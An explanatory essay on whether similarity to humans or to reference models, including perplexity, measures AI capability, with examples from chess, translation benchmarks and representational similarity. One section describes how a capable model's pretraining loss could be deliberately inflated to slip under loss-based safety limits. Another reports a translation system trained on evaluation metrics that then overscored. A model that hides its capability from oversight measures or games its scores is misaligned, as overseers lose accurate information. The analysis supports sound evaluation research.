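A model trained on game records gives each possible move a probability close to the share of players who would choose it. A setting called temperature controls how the model selects a move from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it gave that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

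Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move. Forty of them find it, and the other 60 divide evenly among six blunders. A model that has learned these choices gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time, like the average player. Near 0, it plays the good move every time, because low temperature acts like a vote in which the most popular move wins.

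Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature is necessary in the simplest case. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a model that reproduces the mixture exactly has an average result of

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

where each R is one player's average result. An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the model can't beat the best player.

Researchers trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, giving each model only games by players below a certain rating. The models saw only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but the gain was more than five points in some positions,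 and avoiding a few serious blunders can decide a game.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, the stronger group's moves were less varied, so a vote may have had fewer individual blunders to remove. This explanation fits the results but rests on three sets of games, and the measurement of variety left out most middle-game positions because they occur only once. Small models that play without the board as input may also struggle to get far beyond 1500 for other reasons.

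The vote helps only if players make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 100 players fall into the same trap and 40 find the good move. At low temperature the model always falls into the trap, so it does worse than the average player. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested more directly what happens when experts make different mistakes. They simulated experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on texts by 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

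Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can surpass them. One depends on experts writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. Each is right on 60% of an even mix of the two. If each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that reproduces those texts in proportion is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). It beats both experts even at a temperature of 1, because most of its answers in each field come from the expert in that field.

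The other way is to combine facts. If one expert knows which town a person was born in, and another knows which country the town is in, a model trained on both may be able to name the person's country of birth when neither expert can.

### When human-likeness is the goal

Sometimes people want a system that behaves like a person, mistakes included. For example, a company that tests a form on simulated users needs some of them to misread it the way real users would. In these cases, the more closely the system matches human behaviour, the better it performs.

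Some chess programs are built to play like humans. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts the move that a player of a given rating will make. The paper lists humanlike opponents, natural mistakes and help for chess teachers among its uses. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of Maia matched more than half of human moves, more than other chess engines did. It also had some human biases, such as favoring captures and checks.

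Even here, the choice of similarity measure matters. The usual score for these programs is how often they predict the move the person played. In the example with 100 players and six blunders, a model that always plays the most popular move matches a random player 40% of the time. A model that plays each move as often as people do matches only 22% of the time (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²). The first model scores higher but never blunders, so it would be a poor substitute for a human opponent. Someone who wants realistic mistakes should also check how often the program makes each kind.

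It also matters which people the system should resemble. The first Maia used a separate network for each range of ratings, because a beginner and an expert make different mistakes. Adapting it to one player made it match that player's moves four or five percentage points more often, but *Matilda* reports that this took at least 5,000 of the player's games.

Human-likeness also matters to chart designers, because vision models now sometimes stand in for human readers. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested human-likeness on three tasks besides the silhouettes, including counting the colours in a scatterplot and picking the odd one out of three objects. The models' rankings on different tasks had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that resembles people on one task may not do so on another. Earlier research suggests that people can keep track of only about six to 12 colours in a chart,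 but the models' accuracy did not follow this limit. A model that counts 15 colours correctly has done better than most readers could, so a designer can't use it to find out that a chart has too many.

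## Predicting human text: perplexity as a measure of capability

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, most of it written by people. Later training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Researchers call the pretrained model a base model and score it by how well it predicts text it has not seen. This score measures closeness to human writing, yet it has improved along with capability over many generations of models, so it is the strongest argument for using similarity to measure performance.

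The score is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50% and 0 for 100%. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a text, so lower is better.

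### How loss measures closeness

Suppose writers continue a certain phrase with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time. Three models predict the next word:

| Model | Rain | Snow | Expected loss | KL divergence from the writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 30% | 0.611 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.765 | 0.154 |

No model can do better than 0.611 on average. This is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how often writers choose each word. The rest of each model's loss is its KL divergence:

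expected loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence from the text's source to the model

If p is the true probability of each continuation and q is the model's, the expected loss is the sum of −p ln q, which equals the sum of −p ln p plus the sum of p ln(p/q). The first sum is the entropy, which is the same for every model. Given enough text, ranking models by loss therefore ranks them by closeness to the source of the text.

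Similarity between two models can't show which is better, because that requires correct answers to judge them against. When a model predicts human text, the text is both the reference for comparison and the correct answer, since each prediction is judged against the word that actually follows. Loss therefore measures how well a model predicts text, but it is harder to tell what it implies about performance on other tasks.

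The formula also shows why the size of an improvement is hard to interpret, since nobody knows the entropy of human text. If a model's loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 and the entropy is 0.60, its divergence from the source has fallen by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. If the entropy is 0.30, the divergence has fallen by only about a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.46.

### Why prediction can take more skill than writing

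Someone who writes "7,387 = 83 × 89" may have started with 83 and 89 and multiplied them. A model given only "7,387 =" has to find the factors, which is harder. The author of a detective story knows the murderer from the start, but a model predicting the last chapter has to work it out from the clues. A programmer may have spent a week testing and repairing a program, but a model has to predict each line of the finished file without seeing that work or running any code.

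To predict such texts as well as possible, a model would need abilities that their writers lacked. Agreement with a human expert stops rising once a system matches the expert, but loss can keep falling as a model finds more of the clues in a text.

Loss still penalises corrections of human mistakes. Suppose people answering a certain sum get it right 80% of the time and otherwise always make the same mistake. A model that assigns probabilities of 80% to the right answer and 20% to the mistake has an expected loss of 0.50, and one that assigns 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.59. A model that assigns 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.93, so the model that is most reliable at arithmetic ranks last.

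This affects the accuracy of a base model's writing more than its capability. A model that predicts people's mistakes may also have learned the right answer, and later training can teach it to give that answer, much as sampling at a low temperature let chess models outplay the people they imitated.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress or predict a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a model that predicts text better can be used to store the same text in fewer bits.

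The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced new mathematics. On average (using the geometric mean), these models therefore gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. These small differences multiply over a passage, so the third model would give a typical 100-token passage a probability more than three million times as high as GPT-4 would.

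The test text came from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* described it as the company's best test text because they knew it was not publicly available. Public text may appear in a model's training data, and a model can predict a memorised passage without much skill.

Pachocki also wants perplexity to inform safety limits. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is useful for this purpose because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and because it doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do.

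METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's figures to study the pace of progress in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

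In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation of the change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent slope is a poor guide to future progress, though the improvement in prediction is still real.

### Doubts about the measurement

How a model divides text into tokens can change its average loss per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. It has predicted the whole word equally well, but its average loss per token is only 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

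Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for differences between tokenizers. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. Larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would probably understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

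The philosopher Toby Ord raised another doubt. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so the newer models may have improved more on code than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

Models with public weights provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured perplexity on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. The three results correlated strongly, although correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. Perplexity on code therefore indicated reasonably well how these models predicted text in general, but OpenAI may have changed its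 training data in other ways.

### When equal losses mean equal ability

Loss is most informative when the models were trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) compared models' losses on one body of text with their losses on other texts and on standard tests. Models with the same pretraining data fell close to a single curve, even when they differed in size or had quite different designs, and changing the pretraining data moved the curve. Two models with the same pretraining data and the same loss on one text therefore usually had about the same loss on the tests.

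Two models can have the same loss on a test but different accuracy. Suppose both give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%, so their loss is the same. A model that gives the wrong options 30%, 20% and 10% answers correctly, while one that gives a single wrong option 50% answers incorrectly. Such differences may partly cancel across many questions, but loss alone does not measure how a model divides probability among the wrong answers.

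Keeping the data fixed also excludes much of what makes new models better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. At the scale they tested, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better models to a 3.7-fold increase. The balance may be different for commercial models, which use far more computing power.

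### Gains that loss does not show

The main weakness of loss as a measure of capability is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was much more capable. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering.

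Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models even as older benchmarks become too easy. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about Kaplan's post:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
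| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have losses of about 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains mainly to reinforcement learning, which happens after developers have measured the loss.

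Testing models on human text after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem, because this training rewards successful answers whether or not people would have written them. It can therefore make a model worse at predicting human text while making it better at mathematics, so the model's loss would partly measure the change in how it writes.

The two measures also improve at different rates. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss fell slowly for most of that period. According to 机器之心's report of METR's analysis, loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026, but the index did not speed up to the same extent. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

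Loss also does not show which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A base model that predicts text very well has learned a lot, and later training can add more. The bound is informal because no known formula turns a loss into a minimum test score.

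### How fast models improve at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov estimated how much these other improvements contribute. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model, corrected it for differences in tokenizers, and used it and the finished model's release date to predict the finished model's score on Epoch's index. The two predictors accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

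At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored on average 6.9 points higher on Epoch's index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The gap between o1 and o3 on that index is 4.4 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) remained when perplexity was held constant.

If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because a limit would change what developers work on. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning and improve faster than before at a fixed perplexity, or they might run out of easy gains. The estimate also depends on only 19 models and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available hardware.

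### Making a capable model look weak

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make a model's loss look worse than it should, whereas people usually worry that developers will make a proxy look better. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. A single such token makes the text's average loss infinite, even if the model is extremely capable at everything else.

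A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 lowers the probability of each of these tokens to e⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically zero. This raises its log-perplexity by 0.2, to about 0.96. The model now looks only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it writes almost everything as well as before.

Developers have more realistic ways to raise the loss. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training text. These changes need not harm the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a model's score on a broad set of practical tests, however, would generally mean selling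 a worse product or lying about it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is useful as long as nobody has much to gain from changing it. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and objects mainly to basing a limit on it.

### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

Averaging can also hide a mistake. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that a very common type of language model can have a log-perplexity close to zero on a text and still get it wrong. Their proof uses the task of copying a string of zeros and ones exactly.

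The proof relies on an earlier result about transformers, the design behind most language models. With the usual ways of encoding each token's position, changing one token affects the model's predictions less and less as the input gets longer. Suppose a model can confidently copy any long string of zeros. If the last zero is changed to a one in a long enough string, the model's predictions barely change, so it still writes only zeros and gets the last digit wrong.

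The loss for this mistake may be large, but the average spreads it over the whole string. Suppose the model gives each zero a probability of 99.9% and the final 1 a probability of 0.1%. In a string of 1,000 digits, each of the first 999 adds about 0.001 to the total loss and the last adds 6.9, so the average, which is the log-perplexity, is about 0.008. For 10,000 digits, it falls to 0.0017, compared with 0.0010 for a string that the model copies perfectly.

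More generally, suppose the model copies every beginning of some infinite string with confidence of at least c. Then for every large enough length, there is another string of that length that the model copies incorrectly, and its log-perplexity on that string is at most a tiny amount above −ln(c). The theorem assumes that the model always writes its most probable digit and never gives any digit zero probability.

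Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 digits, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the log-perplexities of the all-zero string and the string ending in a one moved closer, while the probability of correctly copying the second string fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

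The theorem proves that such failures exist, not that they are common in ordinary text. But ordinary text also contains a few tokens that matter much more than the others. Suppose two of the 100 tokens in a solution require reasoning and the other 98 are routine. One model lowers its loss on each routine token by 0.02, for a total of 1.96. Another raises its probability for each difficult token from 10% to 25%, which lowers its total loss by 1.83. The first model has the lower perplexity even though it has not improved at reasoning.

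Measuring loss only on the decisive tokens would reduce this problem, but someone has to decide which tokens those are. Veličković and colleagues note that a variant called LongPPL, which uses far fewer tokens, would not necessarily have the weakness their proof identifies.

### A more accurate model with a worse perplexity

Perplexity can misrank models even when there is only one token to predict, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues study this with two-option questions on which a model is always equally confident. If a is its accuracy and c is the probability it gives its chosen answer, then:

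log-perplexity = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.70. Someone choosing by perplexity would pick the first model, although the second makes fewer mistakes. The second model would need to be right more than 89.3% of the time to have the lower perplexity.

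The second model's overconfidence causes the entire reversal. If it gave its answers a probability of 85% instead of 99%, its log-perplexity would fall to 0.42, even though its answers would be the same. In this simple setting, once each model's confidence matches its accuracy, perplexity correctly ranks all models that do better than guessing.

Pretraining penalises overconfidence directly, so this should be less of a problem for base models on text similar to their training data, but it becomes more likely on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues followed many saved versions of a model as it learned to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. They found that a difference between the training and test data was a major reason perplexity selected the wrong version.

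### Choosing comparisons that loss can support

The link between loss and capability is strongest between base models from one developer with similar training data, tested on the same unseen text. Finished models can also follow the pattern if they have had similar later training. The recent Claude models in 机器之心's article come fairly close to these conditions:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
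| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Lower loss goes with a higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs of models. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scored higher than the August internal model despite having a higher loss. But ordering the models by date would predict their scores about as well, because Anthropic was improving its other training methods at the same time. The table is consistent with pretraining having a strong effect, but it does not show how much of the gain pretraining caused.

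Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, yet they scored within three points of each other on Anthropic's index. Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. If both companies measured loss per character on the same private text, the figures would be comparable as measures of prediction. Differences in training data would still affect how well the figures indicated other abilities.

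After compression, copies of one model can differ in capability even when their predictions are equally close to the original's. Felicio's two pruned copies of Gemma-3 4B had the same KL divergence from the original but very different accuracy in mathematics.

Loss is still a better guide to capability than the computing power used in training. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most advanced models, but 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so Kaplan proposes keeping it as an early warning and adding tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research.

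## From correlation to ranking: how a proxy puts systems in the wrong order

A proxy can correlate strongly with the quality it stands for and still put many pairs of systems in the wrong order, especially pairs of similar quality. Many of the proxies described so far correlate strongly. For example, AI agents' scores for each other had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA. People often defend a proxy by citing such a correlation, but a correlation describes a whole group of systems, and people usually want to know which of two particular systems is better.

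### What a correlation implies about pairs

Suppose someone picks two systems at random from a large group in which the proxy and true quality are jointly normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ. The chance that the proxy puts the two in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
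| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with performance, it puts about one in seven pairs of systems in the wrong order. A ranking of 20 systems contains 190 pairs, so the proxy would misorder about 27 of them.

Across the 45 vision models in *More Accurate, Less Human*, accuracy and κ with people had a rank correlation of 0.38 and put 37% of pairs in opposite orders. The formula also predicts 37%, because a rank correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.40 when scores are normally distributed. But this is an average over very different pairs. The correlation was about 0.6 among the models less accurate than people and 0.06 among the rest. For those correlations, the formula predicts that about 30% of pairs in the first group and 48% in the second would be in opposite orders.

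A proxy is also more likely to misorder two systems when their true quality is close. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus unrelated noise, and its correlation with true quality is 0.9. If two systems' true quality differs by one standard deviation of the group, the proxy orders them correctly 93% of the time. At a quarter of a standard deviation this falls to 64%, and at a tenth to 56%. The true difference must be about 1.1 standard deviations for the proxy to be right 95% of the time.

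### When the systems are close together

The correlation of 0.9 probably won't hold among the best systems alone, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If true quality has a variance of 1 across the whole field, the noise has a variance of 0.23, because √(1 / 1.23) = 0.9. If the standard deviation of true quality is only a quarter as large among the best systems, its variance there is 1/16, or about 0.06, but the noise is as large as before. The correlation then falls to √(0.0625 / 0.297), or about 0.46, and the share of pairs in the right order falls from 86% to 65%.

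Machine translation researchers had met this problem by 2019, when the organisers of WMT compared automatic measures with human ratings. Correlations reached about 0.9 across all systems, but for seven of 18 language pairs they fell towards zero or below as the comparison narrowed to the best four. Using these data, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that, for German to English, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. The two groups share three systems, so a correlation based on four close systems means very little. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in small groups further down the rankings, so the closeness of the systems seems to matter more than their high quality.

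Very bad systems have the opposite effect, because they widen the range. For English to German, a measure called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems. Without two outliers, it was −0.01. Almost any measure can tell a terrible translation system from a decent one, so two easy cases were enough to make this one look excellent. An outlier can also hide a good measure. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed one system.

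The 2025 WMT results show how much the spread in quality still matters. Kocmi and colleagues published human ratings alongside AutoRank, a ranking that combines several automatic measures for most languages. Some measures compare a translation with a human reference, and others are judge models. The table below, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the human translations and tied pairs.

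| | English to Icelandic | English to Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human scores of all 18 systems | 10.5 to 77.6 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| Discordant pairs among all 18 | 9% | 26% |
| Human scores of the best nine | 46.2 to 77.6 | 83.8 to 88.4 |
| Discordant pairs among the best nine | 11% | 50% |

AutoRank ranked the nine best systems for translating into Chinese no better than chance. It did much better on the nine best into Icelandic, which spanned 31 points, compared with five for the Chinese systems. The difference in range is probably not the whole explanation. Different raters' scores for the same translations had a correlation of 0.69 for Icelandic and only 0.23 for Chinese, so noise in the human ratings may account for some of the pairs that AutoRank and the raters ordered differently. The human ratings are also a proxy for quality, and they too are less reliable when systems are close.

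### Correlations do not chain

The evidence that similarity measures performance is often indirect. One study shows that similarity to a strong model correlates with scores on a benchmark, other studies show that those scores correlate with usefulness at work, and it seems to follow that similarity correlates with usefulness.

It doesn't follow, even when both correlations are fairly high. If similarity has a correlation of r with the benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of s with the true goal, the correlation between similarity and the goal can be anywhere in the range

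r × s ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With two correlations of 0.7, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 to 1. Similarity and the goal may be completely unrelated.

Suppose a benchmark weights clear writing and correct reasoning equally, and the two vary independently across models. The benchmark then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. If similarity to a famous model reflects only clear writing, and the goal depends only on correct reasoning, similarity will correlate well with the benchmark but not at all with the goal.

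If similarity is related to the goal only through the benchmark, their correlation is the product of the two links' correlations, 0.49. The proxy would then put about 66% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75% for each link alone. The product is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but the true correlation is only guaranteed to fall within the range. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62, and three guarantee at least 0.22. With four, the correlation can be negative. The only safe way to find out how well similarity tracks the goal is to measure both on the same systems.

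### Why the top scorer is partly lucky

Choosing the system with the highest score introduces a further error. Suppose 20 systems each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 1,000 test questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 82.4% and the lowest about 77.6%, so the ranking will look meaningful even though the systems are equally accurate.

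When systems differ in true quality, part of the leader's advantage over the group average is real. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, where quality and noise had the same spread, that part was half. In general, the expected share is ρ². In the wide field above, where the correlation was 0.9, a leader ten points above average on the proxy would be about eight points above average in true quality. Among the close systems, where rankings attract the most attention, the correlation was 0.46, and a leader with the same proxy advantage would be only about two points above average in true quality.

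The leader is still the best choice if the proxy is the only information available and the proxy's errors are equally large for every system, but luck has probably inflated the leader's score. Testing the leader again on new questions corrects for this, because good luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. However, a model that shares many of the reference's mistakes will probably share them on the new questions too, and will again score too high.

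Some translation systems generate several candidate translations of each passage and use an automatic measure to choose one. Quality-estimation re-ranking chooses the candidate with the highest predicted quality, while minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the one most similar on average to the others. Either method can improve the translation, but it also selects candidates whose quality the measure overestimates. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warned, before the human ratings were available, that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use these methods.

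### Training for the score

Selection can only pick from existing systems or answers, but training for a score can produce new ones that score well without having the quality the score was supposed to show. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving what the students learn. Unlike changing grades, training for a score may also improve the quality itself.

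Automatic scores seem to have ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT too high in the 2025 WMT comparison. Its developers rewarded it during training with scores from XCOMET and GEMBA, two automatic quality measures, and the comparison's automatic ranking, AutoRank, used other versions of both. The system came first in AutoRank for 15 of 16 language pairs. In human ratings, it was the highest-scoring machine system for only one of them, English to Korean, and it ranked somewhere between eighth and 12th for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on the measures may explain the gap. The system was still good, with the best human ratings in its category of smaller, open systems for ten language pairs.

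The results for Egyptian Arabic were much worse. The four systems with the best AutoRank scores, including Shy-hunyuan-MT, all received human scores below 4 out of 100. GPT-4.1 received 77.0, although nine of the rated systems had better automatic scores. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that automatic measures would probably miss. If so, training on those measures would not discourage it.

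Researchers have studied the problem more directly with measures of internal similarity, such as the popular CKA (centred kernel alignment). CKA compares two networks using a table for each, which records how similar that network's activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is a kind of correlation between the two tables, and it equals 1 when they match apart from scale.

Neuroscientists use such measures to assess how closely a model's activity resembles that of a brain. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. A simple classifier could tell from the recordings which of the two a monkey was attending to, and Cloos and colleagues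 tested whether it could also tell from the adjusted numbers as their similarity rose. On one dataset, the adjusted numbers reached a CKA close to 1 but still contained less of this information than the recordings. The same was true of a similarity score based on ordinary linear regression.

CKA can rank systems in the wrong order because it depends mostly on the patterns of activity that vary most. Suppose brain activity has two independent patterns, one with ten times the variance of the other, and a model reproduces only the larger one. CKA is then 10 / √(10² + 1²), or 0.995. If the smaller pattern carries the answer to the task, the model would perform at chance despite its almost perfect similarity score. Another measure, angular Procrustes similarity, falls by about 0.2 in the same example, so a high score is much harder to get without the smaller pattern.

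Even so, no single score counts as good for every measure or dataset. Cloos and colleagues calculated how high each similarity score had to be before the adjusted numbers held most of the task information. On one dataset, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another.

The reverse experiment keeps performance fixed and changes the similarity. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate and measured CKA between each pair of its layers. They then trained it further to keep its original outputs while moving those CKA values towards chosen targets. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible and 85.4% when they made them as different as possible. They also shaped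 the grid of CKA values into a rough picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy no lower than 85.3%.

In one altered network, Davari and colleagues found that training had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest. Such a shift changes CKA greatly but need not affect what later layers compute. In theory, moving one image out of tens of thousands far enough would bring CKA close to zero.

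High CKA also appeared between networks that weren't deliberately trained to produce it. The early layers of a working classifier had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels and those of an untrained network. Davari and colleagues don't conclude that CKA is useless, since some of the changes they made may rarely occur in practice. They recommend using several measures and taking special care with models whose training history is unknown.

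Some measures of internal similarity offer a better guarantee of functional similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as its own measure approached 1, the chance of high functional similarity did too. The reverse did not hold, and the guarantee covers only scores near the maximum.

A more ordinary way to raise a similarity score is to fit each model to the data before comparing it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied this with 20 vision models and about 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. Researchers often apply a linear transformation to a model's internal features to better predict such judgments, then treat the best predictor as the most humanlike model. To test this method, Avitan and Golan used one of the fitted models to simulate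 the judgments, so that they knew the right answer. They then fitted all 20 models to the simulated judgments and checked whether the model that had produced them came first.

The correct model came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated judgments. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the method is informative. But the errors systematically favoured some models over others, and adding more data eventually stopped helping. Fitting improves every model's predictions but also makes the models harder to tell apart. The task is presumably harder with real people, because none of the candidates is exactly right.

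### Safer ways to use a proxy

The simplest precaution is to report similarity and performance separately. "90% agreement with the reference, 84% accuracy" is much harder to misread than a single score that combines the two. Where an answer key exists, counting how many of the reference's mistakes the system shares and how many it corrects shows why the figures differ.

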